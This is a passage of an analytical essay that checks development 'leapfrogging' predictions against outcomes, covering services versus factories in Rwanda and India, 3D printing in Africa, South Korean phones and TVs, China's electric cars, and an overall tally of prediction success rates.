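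Factory productivity also tends to catch up with the world's best. In a 2013 study of 118 countries, the economist Dani Rodrik found that output per worker in formal manufacturing grew faster the further an industry was behind the leaders, even in countries with poor policies and institutions. The gap closed by about 2.9 percent a year. At that rate, an industry with a quarter of the leaders' productivity would reach half in about 24 years. Whole economies don't catch up as reliably, partly because too few people work in such factories.

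Some services share these strengths. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2018 that productivity in several service industries was catching up too, and software companies export a great deal. But the services that export most tend to need graduates, while those that hire people without degrees mostly sell locally.

This matters because total output depends on how many workers move into better jobs, as well as on how much each produces. Suppose, with invented figures, a country has 100 workers who each produce $3,000 a year. If two of them move into software jobs that produce $20,000, total output rises by 11 percent. If 20 move into factory jobs that produce only $8,000, it rises by 33 percent.

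### Factory jobs are peaking earlier

In a 2016 paper, Rodrik argued that developing countries were losing the chance to grow through manufacturing. He used data on 42 countries from the mid-twentieth century to the early 2010s to estimate the share of workers a country of a given size and income would have in manufacturing, and found that this share had fallen from decade to decade. Since 1990, countries had reached peak manufacturing employment at about 40 percent of the income level at which countries reached it before. He called this premature deindustrialization.

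The differences between individual countries are even larger. In western European countries such as Britain, Sweden and Italy, factory employment peaked when income was around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, it seemed to have peaked at around $700. At India's peak, in 2002, factories employed only 13 percent of workers.

Rodrik thought rich countries had lost factory jobs mainly to better technology, while many developing countries had lost them to trade. When those developing countries opened their markets, cheap imports undercut local factories. Latin America did worst, while Asian countries that exported manufactured goods largely avoided these losses.

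Later research makes this picture less bleak. Nobuya Haraguchi and colleagues found in 2017 that manufacturing's share of employment in developing countries as a group had not fallen since 1970. Factories had become concentrated in a few populous countries, above all China. Hagen Kruse and colleagues later built a database covering 51 countries up to 2018. It shows factory employment rising again in much of sub-Saharan Africa, so Rodrik concluded too quickly that many of those countries were past their peak.

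But many of the new African jobs were in small, unregistered workshops, which rarely export or catch up with the world's best firms. Rodrik and three other economists found that in Tanzania and Ethiopia, larger factories became more productive but hired few people, while small firms hired many without becoming more productive.

Nobody has yet shown that an ordinary country can grow rich without factory jobs. Jesus Felipe, Aashish Mehta and Changyong Rhee found that practically all of today's rich economies had employed more than 18 to 20 percent of their workers in manufacturing at some time since 1970. The usual exceptions are places with a lot of oil, or with a small population and many tourists.

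### Rwanda's Vision 2020

In July 2000, six years after the genocide, Rwanda's Ministry of Finance and Economic Planning published *Rwanda Vision 2020*, a plan to turn a country of subsistence farmers into a "knowledge-based society", with services as "the most important engine of Rwanda's economy". The plan aimed to raise income from $290 per person to $900 by 2020, which the ministry thought would require growth of at least 7 percent a year.

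The plan still called for industry to grow to 26 percent of GDP. It cited the East Asian "Tigers" as proof that such a transformation was possible. The World Bank Group's evaluation office, IEG, names Singapore as the inspiration. Singapore was an awkward model for an economy led by services, because about 30 percent of its workers were in manufacturing by 1980.

In 2012 the government raised most of the targets. The country had already met 12 of the original 47, according to the revised plan, *Rwanda Vision 2020* (Republic of Rwanda, 2012). The table compares both sets of targets with what happened.

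| Measure | Target set in 2000 | Target set in 2012 | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $900 | $1,240 | $803 | Missed both |
| Services, share of output | 42% | 55% | 51% | Met the original |
| Industry, share of output | 26% | 20% | 20% | Met the revised, lower target |
| Agriculture, share of output | 33% | 25% | 29% | Met the original |
| Jobs outside farming | 1.4 million | 3.2 million | 2.0 million (2019) | Met the original |
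| People who depend on farming | 50% | 50% | About 61% of workers | Missed |
| People in poverty | 30% | 20% | 38% (2017) | Missed both |
| People with electricity | 35% | 75% | 43% (early 2018) | Met the original |

The income and output figures come from the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2025). In that report, the three sectors make up 92 percent of GDP in 2020, and taxes on products make up the rest. The plan's shares add up to about 100 percent, so the table leaves taxes out. The poverty rate comes from *Vision 2050*, the Republic of Rwanda's successor to that plan.

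The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall in income. Rwanda's economy shrank by 3.4 percent in 2020, but income had been only $836 per person in 2019. It passed $900 in 2022, when it reached $1,005. Because of inflation, a Rwandan would have needed about $1,350 in 2020 to buy what $900 had bought in 2000, when the ministry wrote the plan.

Rwanda still did much better than most poor countries. Its economy grew by an average of 7.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2020, about the rate the ministry had said the country needed. Economists dispute the official figures for growth and poverty, however. Donors and the government paid for much of the investment behind that growth. DALFA's *Rwanda vision 2020 development programme scrutiny* (2020), a critique from opposition politician Victoire Ingabire's party, puts aid at nearly 60 percent of investment.

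Rwanda met the services target with little change in its economy. In the statistics institute's current figures, services already made up 48 percent of output in 2000, above the plan's target for 2020, and their share rose only three percentage points over the next 20 years. Most of the service sector had little to do with a knowledge economy. Its largest parts in 2020 were trade, real estate, public administration and transport, while information and communication made up 2 percent of GDP. FES, a German political foundation, reports that the digital industry employed 12,026 people, or about a third of 1 percent of employed Rwandans.

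Manufacturing's share of GDP fell slightly, from 10 to 9 percent. Manufacturing provided 5.8 percent of employment in 2020, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey Annual Report 2020* (2021).

The same survey puts agriculture at about 40 percent of employment, but by international convention it leaves out 1.8 million people who mainly grew food for their own families. Including them raises farming's share to about 61 percent. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey Trends November 2020 (Q4)* (2025) shows that this share changes a lot with the seasons, rising from 55.5 percent in August 2020 to 65.4 percent in November. Even the August figure was above the 50 percent target, though it was a large drop from 2000, when the ministry estimated that about 90 percent of Rwandans depended on farming.

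A knowledge economy also needs schools that teach children to read. In a test that the Bank's evaluators cite, 85 percent of Rwandan pupils were "below comprehension" at the end of their third year. Many of those children will be looking for work in the 2030s, and most will be better prepared for jobs in garment factories than for office jobs.

The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) 2025* (2026) reports income of $1,156 per person in 2025, using a revised method that gives slightly higher figures. That is still below the government's target of $1,240 for 2020. The New Times' *Rwanda's services sector leads in job creation* puts industry's share of employment at 17.2 percent in 2024, which is lower than in 2020. The government now aims for more than $4,036 per person by 2035, which would require income in dollars to grow by about 13 percent a year.

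### The case for services in South Asia

India had already gone much further with services, and around 2010 two economists presented it as a model for other latecomers. In *The Service Revolution*, a World Bank policy note, Ghani and Kharas (2010) argued that services could now drive rapid income growth, job creation and poverty reduction. Ghani, who advised the Bank on South Asia, wrote more boldly in a newspaper article, also titled *The service revolution*, that India "has leapfrogged over the manufacturing sector, going straight from agriculture into services."

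Ghani's main example was the city of Hyderabad. Between 1998 and 2008, service exports from its state rose 45-fold and employment in information technology rose 20-fold, according to *The Service Revolution in South Asia* (2009), a World Bank volume. He thought the internet had removed the old limits on services, because companies could now produce many of them in one country and sell them in another. In his view, Africa therefore would not have to wait until China became too expensive for factory work.

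In a longer version for the economics site VoxEU, he compared growth in 134 countries between 2000 and 2005. Growth in services went with faster overall growth, and the link looked stronger than for manufacturing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because services make up around half of a typical economy and manufacturing perhaps 15 percent. If services grow by 10 percent, that by itself raises GDP by 5 percent, while the same growth in manufacturing adds only 1.5 percent. The link would therefore look stronger for services even if they did nothing to help the rest of the economy.

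Ghani was right about exports. India exported about $387 billion of services in the year to March 2025, roughly three times as much as in 2010 and not far behind its goods exports. Income per person has about doubled since 2010, to around $2,700.

India's output may have shifted straight from agriculture to services, but employment has not shifted on anything like the same scale. The technology industry directly employs just under 6 million people, about 1 percent of the country's workers. In the official labor survey for 2023–24, services of all kinds employed about 30 percent of workers, construction 12 percent and manufacturing 11 percent. Agriculture employed 46 percent, up from 42.5 percent five years earlier.

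Services can raise incomes without being exported, and a study by Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti suggests that this happened in India. It found that shops, restaurants and other local services became much more productive between 1987 and 2011, and that this was an important reason living standards rose. But the gains went mostly to richer people in cities.

### Rajan and Lamba's argument

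Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, and the economist Rohit Lamba made a new case for services in their 2023 book *Breaking the Mould*. They accept that China and others grew rich through low-skilled factory work, but doubt that India can repeat this. China still dominates that work, machines do more of it, and rich countries are less willing to import the goods it produces. Assembling goods also earns much less than designing them. Rajan and Lamba think India should concentrate on exporting services, including design and engineering for manufacturers elsewhere.

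Rajan and Lamba want India to spend less on subsidizing factories, not to give up on them. They object, for example, to the subsidy for semiconductors. Governments agreed to cover about 70 percent of the cost of a plant in Gujarat that packages and tests memory chips. Rajan and Lamba would rather spend such money on schools, universities and health.

They argue more convincingly against copying China than for relying on services instead. Better schools would mostly help today's children, but hundreds of millions of adults have already left school. Those adults would need jobs as drivers, cooks, builders and shop assistants, serving people who earn money from exports. This happens around Bangalore and Hyderabad, but services could do what factories did only if each export job supported a great many others. The plan also depends on foreign demand for Indian office work, some of which AI may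 take over.

Critics who want more factories have a similar problem. India's government has promoted manufacturing since 2014 under the slogan "Make in India", but manufacturing's share of employment has hardly changed.

### 3D printing in Africa

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, usually in plastic or metal. In the 2010s, enthusiasts often suggested that the technology would let African countries skip mass production, as they had skipped landlines. In 2013 the Togolese inventor Kodjo Afate Gnikou attracted worldwide attention by building a working printer largely from discarded electronics.

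Political leaders tended to make broader claims. *The Need for a Leapfrog Strategy*, a 2020 commentary from the American think tank CSIS, quotes Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, as saying in 2018 that the technologies of the "fourth industrial revolution" would let less-developed countries "leapfrog traditional industry into modern industry". That label usually includes 3D printing, robots and AI. The commentary also quotes Ghana's science policy, which aimed to "leap-frog" to more knowledge-intensive technologies. But one of the policy's goals was to manufacture solar equipment, which would mean moving to better factories rather than skipping them.

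3D printing suits small production runs better than large ones. In a made-up example, a mold for a plastic lid costs $20,000 and each lid then costs 20 cents, while a printer makes lids for $4 each with no mold. For 1,000 lids, printing costs $4,000 and molding costs $20,200. For 100,000 lids, printing costs $400,000 and molding costs $40,000. Molding becomes cheaper after about 5,300 lids. Most of what poor households buy, such as buckets, shoes and cooking pots, sells in far larger numbers than that.

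Because each hearing aid has to fit a particular ear, manufacturers had switched almost entirely to 3D-printed shells by about 2007. The economists Caroline Freund, Alen Mulabdic and Michele Ruta found that trade in hearing aids grew by more than half compared with what they would otherwise have expected. Trade should have fallen if printing had moved production close to customers, but a few countries that already had the skills and equipment kept supplying the rest of the world.

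Africa has very little 3D printing capacity. In the late 2010s, the consultancy Wohlers Associates estimated from industry surveys that Africa, Latin America and the Middle East together had only about 5 percent of the world's industrial printers. South Africa has much of the continent's advanced equipment, including a very large machine that its state research council and an aerospace company developed to print titanium aircraft parts. Elsewhere, universities, hospitals and small workshops mostly use desktop printers to make artificial limbs, spare parts and teaching models. This work can be valuable, especially where a replacement part would take months to arrive, but it employs few people.

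Construction companies have tried larger printers. In 2021 the company 14Trees opened a school in Malawi after printing its walls in 18 hours. Builders still had to add the roof, doors and windows, and the printer used factory-made cement.

Rich countries haven't replaced factories with 3D printers either, so African countries that wait for printers to replace mass production have no example to follow. The 3D printing industry earns roughly $15 billion a year worldwide, about a tenth of 1 percent of what manufacturing adds to the world economy. Mobile phones, by contrast, were already spreading quickly when people predicted that Africa would skip landlines.

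### A skipped stage or a missing one

Rwanda and India both have few factory workers for their population. Such a country has skipped factories if the people who would have worked in them have moved into services that pay at least as well. If those people are still growing food on small plots or selling phone credit by the road, the country has not yet reached the factory stage.

By this test, Rwanda has not skipped factories. India has done so for a small, well-educated part of its workforce. This group is large enough to change the country's exports but not how most Indians earn a living.

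### The verdicts

The prediction in Rwanda's plan did not come true, because income was 11 percent below target and services had not replaced farming as most people's work. Income was the plan's central promise, and the target for services was lower than the share services already had. A more lenient scorer might still say "partly", since the country met several of its original targets. The 2012 targets revise the same prediction, so they don't count as a second miss.

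It is too early to judge the other predictions. Ghani and Kharas's prediction runs to 2030, and so far it looks more accurate for exports and income than for jobs. Hun Sen's runs to 2038, but Cambodia still depends heavily on garment factories, a traditional industry.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's government, 2000: a knowledge-based economy led by services will replace subsistence farming and raise income to $900 per person | 2020 | Did not |
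| Ghani and Kharas, 2010: services can lead rapid growth, job creation and poverty reduction in latecomers | 2030 | Too early; strong exports in India, but few jobs from them |
| Hun Sen, 2018: new technologies will let less-developed countries leapfrog traditional industry | 2038 | Too early |
| Rajan and Lamba, 2023: India can grow rich through services without copying China's low-skilled factories | 2043 | Too early |
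| Technology enthusiasts, 2010s: 3D printing will let Africa skip mass production | None | Not counted, because it has no single author or date; no sign of it so far |

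## Starting production with the newest generation of technology

A country that builds factories can try to skip the older products that rich countries made first. South Korea tried this with digital phones and televisions, and China with electric cars. Both succeeded in selling the new products, but their companies already had years of experience with older ones, so it isn't clear how much they skipped.

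### Three ways to catch up

*Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging* (Lee and Lim, 2001), a study of six South Korean industries, describes three patterns. Some firms follow the leaders' path, making the same series of products but moving through it faster. Others skip an older generation and start with the one the leaders sell now. A few create a new path by adopting a technology before the leaders do, or by taking a technical route that the leaders passed over.

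Lee later explained the trade-offs between old, current and emerging technology. Old technology is cheap and its owners don't much mind sharing it, but it suits only the low end of the market. Owners of current technology may refuse to license it to a newcomer with low wages, because that newcomer would become a serious rival. With emerging technology, a newcomer can avoid many of the leaders' patents but takes on the risks of entering early.

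Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983 with a 64-kilobit chip, using a design from the American company Micron, and skipped the smaller chips that American and Japanese firms had started with. South Korean makers of televisions and personal computers didn't leapfrog, and mostly followed the same path as earlier firms.

### South Korea's digital phones

In the late 1980s the American company Motorola led the world in mobile phones, which were still analogue. Europe was settling on a digital standard, GSM. South Korea's communications ministry instead chose CDMA, a digital technology in which many calls share the same frequencies and each call has its own code. CDMA was expected to fit more calls into the available spectrum, but nobody had yet built a commercial network with it.

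The ministry made CDMA development a national research project in 1989. A contract with Qualcomm, the American company behind the core technology, followed in 1991, and in 1993 the ministry declared CDMA the national standard. Samsung, LG and the country's mobile operator all had strong reservations. According to Lee, officials reasoned that South Korea would never catch up with the leaders by following their established standards.

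The government carried much of the risk. It helped to pay for the research, and its research institute tracked foreign developments and worked with the companies on the system. It also guaranteed the companies customers at home by setting a national standard. Phone users shared the risk without having a choice, since they would have been left with a poor network if CDMA had failed.

Commercial CDMA service began in 1996 and gave Samsung an early market, though Qualcomm collected royalties of more than 5 percent of the price of each handset. By 2012 Samsung was the world's largest phone maker, but to grow that large it also had to learn to make GSM phones, because most of the world had chosen GSM.

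### Digital television

Japanese companies developed analogue high-definition television in the 1980s and promoted it in Seoul during the 1988 Olympics, hoping that South Korea would adopt it. The South Korean government set up a committee with 17 companies, institutes and universities to work on high-definition sets. In 1990 the American company General Instrument showed that a digital version was possible. *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee, Lim and Song, 2005) describes how the South Koreans switched to digital in 1991 and overtook Japan.

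American regulators had not yet chosen a digital standard, so the South Korean group worked on four candidates at once, with Samsung, LG, Daewoo and Hyundai taking one each. The first stage cost about $100 million over five years, and the government and the companies each paid half. Managers at Samsung and LG later said that their companies would have stopped funding such an uncertain project without the government's backing.

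In October 1993 the group demonstrated a working prototype, but it filled several cabinets. The government was ready to declare success, but the companies persuaded it to pay for a second stage, in which they shrank the electronics onto a few chips. They had sets ready for sale in 1998. South Korea had no digital broadcasts until 2001, so all the early sets went abroad. Demand was fairly predictable, because American regulators had ordered the largest commercial stations to start broadcasting digitally by May 1999 and the rest by 2002.

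South Korean companies' exports rose from $268 million in 2001 to $974 million in 2002. These figures overstate the leapfrogging, because many of the products were screens that needed a separate box to receive a digital signal. The exports therefore reflected the companies' skill in making screens as well as their digital technology.

Samsung and LG skipped analogue high-definition television, which Japan had spent years developing and which never had much of a market outside Japan. But they had been making ordinary analogue sets for decades, and Lee and colleagues report that about 60 percent of the production process for a digital set was the same as for an analogue one.

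Both cases had already succeeded when researchers chose them. In 2006 South Korea tried again with WiBro, its own version of WiMAX, using much the same method as it had for CDMA. The same government institute had developed WiBro with Samsung, but this time the rest of the world chose the rival standard, LTE. WiBro never had much more than a million subscribers, and the operators closed it in 2018.

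### Learning step by step

Mike Hobday, a British researcher on innovation, thinks "leapfrogging" is the wrong description of how East Asian companies caught up. In *Technological learning in Singapore* (1994), he tested the idea on that country's electronics industry. Firms there usually started making a product only after it had matured. Much of what they learned, such as precision engineering and basic manufacturing, was older than electronics, and they learned it slowly.

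Hobday (2011), in *Learning from Asia's Success*, describes a similar path for Samsung. In 1969 it began assembling simple radios and black-and-white televisions in a joint venture with the Japanese company Sanyo. For decades it made goods for foreign companies, which supplied designs and training and sold the goods under their own brands. Samsung learned first to improve the manufacturing process and then to adjust the designs. Only from the mid-1990s did it rely more on its own research. Hobday calls this process a "hard slog". Western companies tend to go in the other direction, from research to mass production.

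This kind of contract work still made up 70 to 80 percent of South Korea's electronics exports in the early 1990s, when the country's companies were developing CDMA phones and digital televisions. The same companies were therefore leapfrogging and doing slow contract work at the same time. Lee doesn't really dispute this. He compares leapfrogging to flying a balloon, which takes skill as well as good weather, and advises firms that lag far behind to build up some ability in a niche before they try it.

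The remaining disagreement is about how much earlier experience a new technology makes unnecessary. A producer can skip the skills that the technology replaces but still needs the others. Steinmueller (2001), in *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries*, shows that how much a producer can skip varies even within electronics. Engineers once drew the layout of circuit boards by hand, but software made that skill almost irrelevant, so newcomers could skip it. A company that wants to make the tiny circuits in watches, however, benefits from having made small things before.

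### China's cars before 2009

China's car industry produced only 222,000 vehicles a year when the country began opening up to foreign companies. Gallagher reports in *Foreign Technology in China's Automobile Industry* that all the major Chinese carmakers formed joint ventures with foreign companies, partly to get better technology. In principle, China could have gone straight to the cleanest and most efficient cars of the time.

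Gallagher (2006), in *Limits to Leapfrogging in Energy Technologies?*, found that China's car industry had not leapfrogged to the newest technology. Until the late 1990s, the three main joint ventures with American carmakers brought little improvement in fuel use or pollution. In her book on Beijing Jeep, Shanghai GM and Chang'an Ford, which drew on 90 interviews, she concluded that China had so far missed the opportunity to leapfrog. Chinese companies couldn't produce the best technology themselves, and weak fuel and pollution rules gave foreign partners little reason to bring it.

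In 2000 Wan Gang, an engineer at Audi in Germany, wrote to the Chinese government that China's car industry could begin its leap ahead with clean-energy cars. The government funded research on electric vehicles from 2001, and Wan became science minister in 2007. He also had high hopes for hydrogen fuel cells, but hardly any car buyers have chosen them.

### From a missed target to half the market

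In January 2009 the government set its first sales target, which was for "new energy vehicles" to make up 5 percent of new car sales by 2011. The category included ordinary hybrids as well as electric cars. In 2011 Chinese buyers bought about 8,000 electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids, less than 0.1 percent of a market of more than 14 million passenger cars. Sales of ordinary hybrids were too low to make up the difference.

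Wang and Kimble (2011) described some of the obstacles in *Leapfrogging to electric vehicles*, written before the target's deadline. The battery made up half the cost of an electric car. A charging station cost about 3 million yuan ($438,000), and the two oil companies that owned some 47,000 filling stations had made no firm commitment to add chargers. Electric cars would stay expensive until companies made more of them, but few people would buy them at those prices.

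Later targets had better results. The table covers electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids, including buses, and its outcome figures come from China's carmakers' association.

| Target | Set in | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of new car sales | 2009 | 2011 | Less than 0.1 percent |
| 500,000 sold in total | 2012 | 2015 | About 450,000 |
| 5 million sold in total | 2012 | 2020 | About 5.5 million |
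| About 20 percent of new vehicle sales | 2020 | 2025 | 48 percent |

Companies in China sold 16.5 million plug-in vehicles in 2025, including exports. Within China, plug-ins made up just over half of all new vehicles sold. Plug-in exports doubled that year to 2.6 million, but still made up only 37 percent of the 7.1 million vehicles China exported.

Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, estimated that state support for China's electric vehicle industry came to about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. Buyers got subsidies and tax exemptions, and in cities such as Shanghai they also got a free license plate that would have cost tens of thousands of yuan for a petrol car. In 2016 the finance ministry found that several bus makers had claimed subsidies for vehicles they never built. Since January 2026 buyers have had to pay half the normal purchase tax.

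*How the Chinese government promoted a global automobile industry* (Chu, 2011) argues that China's car policy was often ineffective at first but improved as the central government learned from local experiments. The record on electric cars fits that description, although a strict assessment in 2011 would have rated the policy a complete failure.

### What the older industries contributed

China's electric carmakers relied heavily on its petrol car industry, which was making 13.6 million vehicles a year by 2009. Electric and petrol cars need much the same bodies, brakes, seats, paint shops and assembly lines, and China already had suppliers for nearly all of them. Nio and Xpeng, two of the best-known electric start-ups, paid older carmakers to build their first models.

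The battery industry was at least as important. BYD began making batteries in 1995 and became one of the world's largest suppliers before it bought a small state-owned carmaker in 2003. It sold a petrol car first, then introduced a plug-in hybrid in 2008. CATL, now the world's largest maker of car batteries, grew out of a company that made batteries for phones and music players. By about 2010, more than 1,000 Chinese companies were also assembling electric bicycles, with hardly any foreign technology.

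What China skipped was a place among the leaders in engines and gearboxes. German, Japanese and American companies had spent a century improving these parts, and Chinese companies were still well behind. An electric car doesn't need them, so this is a case where the new technology replaced the skill that the latecomer lacked. It also left the leaders with the problem that Japanese television makers had faced, since they had billions invested in the technology that was losing ground. (Plug-in hybrids, which make up a large part of Chinese sales, do need an engine, though a less demanding one.)

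Drivers in China did not skip petrol cars. At the end of 2024, the country had 353 million cars and similar motor vehicles, and only 31 million of them were electric or plug-in hybrids. The rest come to almost 230 for every 1,000 people, which is far fewer than in the United States.

### Who was right about China

Wang and Kimble offered three scenarios rather than a forecast. In the first, China would import the core technology once it matured, then become the largest producer. In the second, it would dominate a niche such as electric bicycles or the slow, cheap electric cars that farmers were buying for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan. In the most ambitious, China would set technical standards, such as the design of the charging plug, that the rest of the world would have to follow.

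China did become the largest producer of electric cars, but it started well before the technology had matured, and it now leads in batteries instead of importing them. Europe and North America did not adopt China's charging plug, so Chinese companies fit the local one to the cars they export. They got ahead mainly by making good batteries and cars cheaply.

Wang and Kimble also listed weaknesses that were grounds for skepticism in 2011. China had few patents in the field, foreign companies controlled several key components, and ministries coordinated badly. These weaknesses were real but did not prove decisive over the next fifteen years.

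Gallagher's findings have held up better than a quick reading of the title suggests. She described what had happened by the late 1990s and said that Chinese companies' abilities and the government's energy and environmental policies would have to improve. Both improved before electric cars took off.

Elon Musk's skepticism looks worse in hindsight. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 about BYD as a competitor to Tesla, he laughed and said BYD's product wasn't very good. In 2025 BYD sold about 2.3 million fully electric cars and Tesla sold about 1.6 million.

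### Electric cars in Ethiopia and Nepal

Countries that make few cars can still use cars made in China. Ethiopia banned imports of petrol and diesel cars in January 2024, largely to save the foreign currency it was spending on fuel. It has cheap hydropower, and officials say more than 100,000 electric vehicles are on its roads. That is fewer than one for every 1,000 of its about 130 million people, and around half of Ethiopians have no electricity at home.

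Nepal used taxes instead of a ban, charging much higher import duties on petrol cars than on electric ones. It also often has more hydropower than it can use in the rainy season. About three-quarters of the passenger cars it imported in the year to mid-2025 were electric, compared with almost none five years earlier. But most Nepalis who own a vehicle have a motorcycle, and nearly all motorcycles there still run on petrol.

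Many of these buyers are getting their first car, so they have skipped petrol cars in the way that people whose first phone was a mobile skipped landlines. So far they are a small and fairly well-off group. In both countries, government policy made petrol cars hard to buy or very expensive, so it is difficult to say how many people would have chosen electric cars otherwise.

### Whether the strategy works in general

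South Korean phones and Chinese cars show that a latecomer can start with a new generation of technology and do well, but these examples can't show how often this happens. *Sustainable innovation through leapfrogging* (Watson and Sauter, 2011) reviewed the research and four case studies of cleaner technology, and found that leapfrogging was possible but succeeded for different reasons in each case. Watson and Sauter thought governments that try it should expect some trial and error.

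Wang, Wei and Wong (2010), in *Does a Leapfrogging Growth Strategy Raise Growth Rate?*, tested whether leapfrogging affects whole economies. They defined a leapfrogging strategy as policies that push a country into more advanced industries than its income and skills would normally support. Such policies are hard to compare directly, so they used exports as a sign of them. They tested whether countries whose exports in 1992 were unusually sophisticated for their income and education grew faster over the next eleven years.

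An earlier study by Ricardo Hausmann, Jason Hwang and Dani Rodrik had found that countries grew faster if they exported the kinds of products that richer countries export. It rated each product by the average income of the countries that export it, then scored each country by the average rating of its exports. If the exporters of shirts have an average income of $4,000 and the exporters of laptops $20,000, a country that exports equal amounts of both scores $12,000. Wang, Wei and Wong repeated the test and got a similar result. With education taken into account, a score 10 percent higher went with growth about 0.3 percentage points faster each year.

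But a country that only assembles cheap laptops from imported parts gets the same score as one that designs expensive ones. The three economists therefore adjusted for price. If the country's laptops sell for half as much as those from rich countries, they count as $10,000 instead of $20,000, and the country's score falls to $7,000. With this adjustment, the link to growth disappeared once they allowed for education. They also found no link between growth and how closely a country's exports resembled those of rich countries. When they used a narrow list of high-tech products, they found a link at first, but it disappeared once they accounted for how fast each country's exports had become more sophisticated.

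They concluded that there was "no systematic evidence that suggests that the odds are favorable". Promoting one industry takes money and workers away from others, so an industry can succeed while overall growth stays ordinary. However, the test covers only about 40 to 50 countries, and exports are an imperfect guide to policy because a country with good engineers might export advanced goods without any special strategy. The results are a reason to doubt that leapfrogging strategies reliably raise growth, but they don't show that the strategies never do.

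Wang and colleagues also quote a 1997 forecast by a Philippine government council that within the first decade of the new century the country would be "a knowledge center in the Asia Pacific region" and a leader in information technology education. The Philippines became one of the world's largest providers of call centers, but not a regional leader in technology.

### Made in China 2025

China's record outside cars is mixed. In 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to move into advanced manufacturing in ten sectors, including electric vehicles, aircraft, robots and computer chips. An accompanying roadmap set a target for Chinese brands to sell 3 million electric vehicles a year by 2025, and BYD alone sold more than that.

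In an April 2025 assessment of the plan, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China judged that China had reached technological leadership in shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars but had fallen short in aerospace and high-end robots. The plan had called for manufacturing output to grow faster than its 2015 rate of 7 percent, but it grew by 6.1 percent in 2024. The chamber also blamed the plan for excess capacity and price wars. Its members compete with the companies that China subsidized, so it had reason to stress the plan's harms, though the growth figures are official.

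China's new airliner, the C919, still flies with Western engines, and Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign equipment to make the most advanced chips. In these industries, each generation of technology builds on the one before, so a newcomer has to learn much of what the leaders learned. Chinese carmakers could avoid combustion engines by using electric motors and batteries, but aircraft makers do not yet have a similar replacement for jet engines.

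### The verdicts

Wan Gang's proposal had no deadline, so it is assessed here as of 2020. By then China was the world's largest maker and buyer of electric cars, but about 95 percent of the vehicles it sold that year were neither electric nor plug-in hybrids, so the proposal had only partly come true. The new technology would look much stronger in an assessment five years later, but the verdict would probably be the same because the petrol car industry had also grown enormously.

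The table omits the South Korean projects because historians reconstructed the ministry's reasoning after CDMA had succeeded, and counting it as a prediction would bias the results toward successful predictions. The government sales targets are not leapfrogging claims, since a country could meet any of them while still building more petrol cars.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wan Gang, 2000: clean-energy cars can be the starting point for China's car industry to leap ahead | 2020 | Partly |
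| China's government, 2009: new energy vehicles will be 5 percent of new car sales | 2011 | Not a leapfrogging claim; missed by a wide margin |
| China's government, 2012: 5 million electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids sold in total | 2020 | Not a leapfrogging claim; met |
| Made in China 2025 roadmap, 2015: Chinese brands will sell 3 million new energy vehicles a year | 2025 | Not a leapfrogging claim; far exceeded |
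| Philippine technology council, 1997: the country will be a knowledge center for the region | 2010 | Not a leapfrogging claim, since it names no stage to skip; did not happen |
| Gallagher, 2006: China's joint ventures had brought little leapfrogging by the late 1990s | None | Not a forecast; right about the period it covered |
| Wang and Kimble, 2011: three ways China might leapfrog to electric cars | None | Not a leapfrogging claim; scenarios, of which the one about volume came closest |
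| Musk, 2011: BYD is not a serious competitor to Tesla | 2031 | Not a leapfrogging claim; wrong by 2025 |

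## How often the predictions came true, and what separated hits from misses

The eight groups of predictions contain 23 leapfrogging claims. Eleven are still too early to judge. Of the other 12, one came true, five partly came true and six did not.

| Group | Came true | Partly | Did not | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones instead of landlines | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wireless internet instead of cables | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
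| Solar power instead of the grid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Growth on less energy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mobile money instead of banks and cards | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital government instead of paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Services instead of factories | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Starting with the newest products | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The only clear success is Negroponte's 1995 prediction that developing nations would leapfrog rich countries' telecommunications. The base rate is therefore 1 in 12, or 8 percent. If each "partly" counts as half a success, it rises to 29 percent.

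Claims about the same event aren't independent. Negroponte's and Eager's predictions both benefited from the boom in mobile phones, for example, so counting them separately gives that boom too much weight. The table below therefore also shows an average by group, which is the average of the eight groups' success rates. The right-hand column leaves out the two telephone claims.

| Measure | All claims | Without telephones |
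|---|---|---|
| Came true, by claim | 8% | 0% |
| Came true, by group | 6% | 0% |
| "Partly" counts as half, by claim | 29% | 20% |
| "Partly" counts as half, by group | 28% | 21% |
| Laplace's rule, by claim | 14% | 8% |

Laplace's rule estimates a success rate from a small number of cases. It adds one to the hits and two to the claims, so 1 out of 12 becomes 2 out of 14, or 14 percent. This keeps the estimate above zero even when no claim has succeeded, since ten failures don't make an eleventh certain. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before anyone looked at the results. On that assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 3 and 32 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the claims as independent.

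### How much the choice of claims matters

With only 12 claims, one verdict can change the result a lot. Negroponte's claim counts as a success only if "telecommunications infrastructures" is read narrowly. On the wider reading, it was only partly right, so none of the 12 claims came true and Laplace's rule gives 7 percent.

Including missing claims could instead raise the rate. Adding South Korea's digital phones and televisions as hits, for example, would raise the strict rate to 3 in 14, or 21 percent. But adding cases because they succeeded makes leapfrogging look more common than it is.

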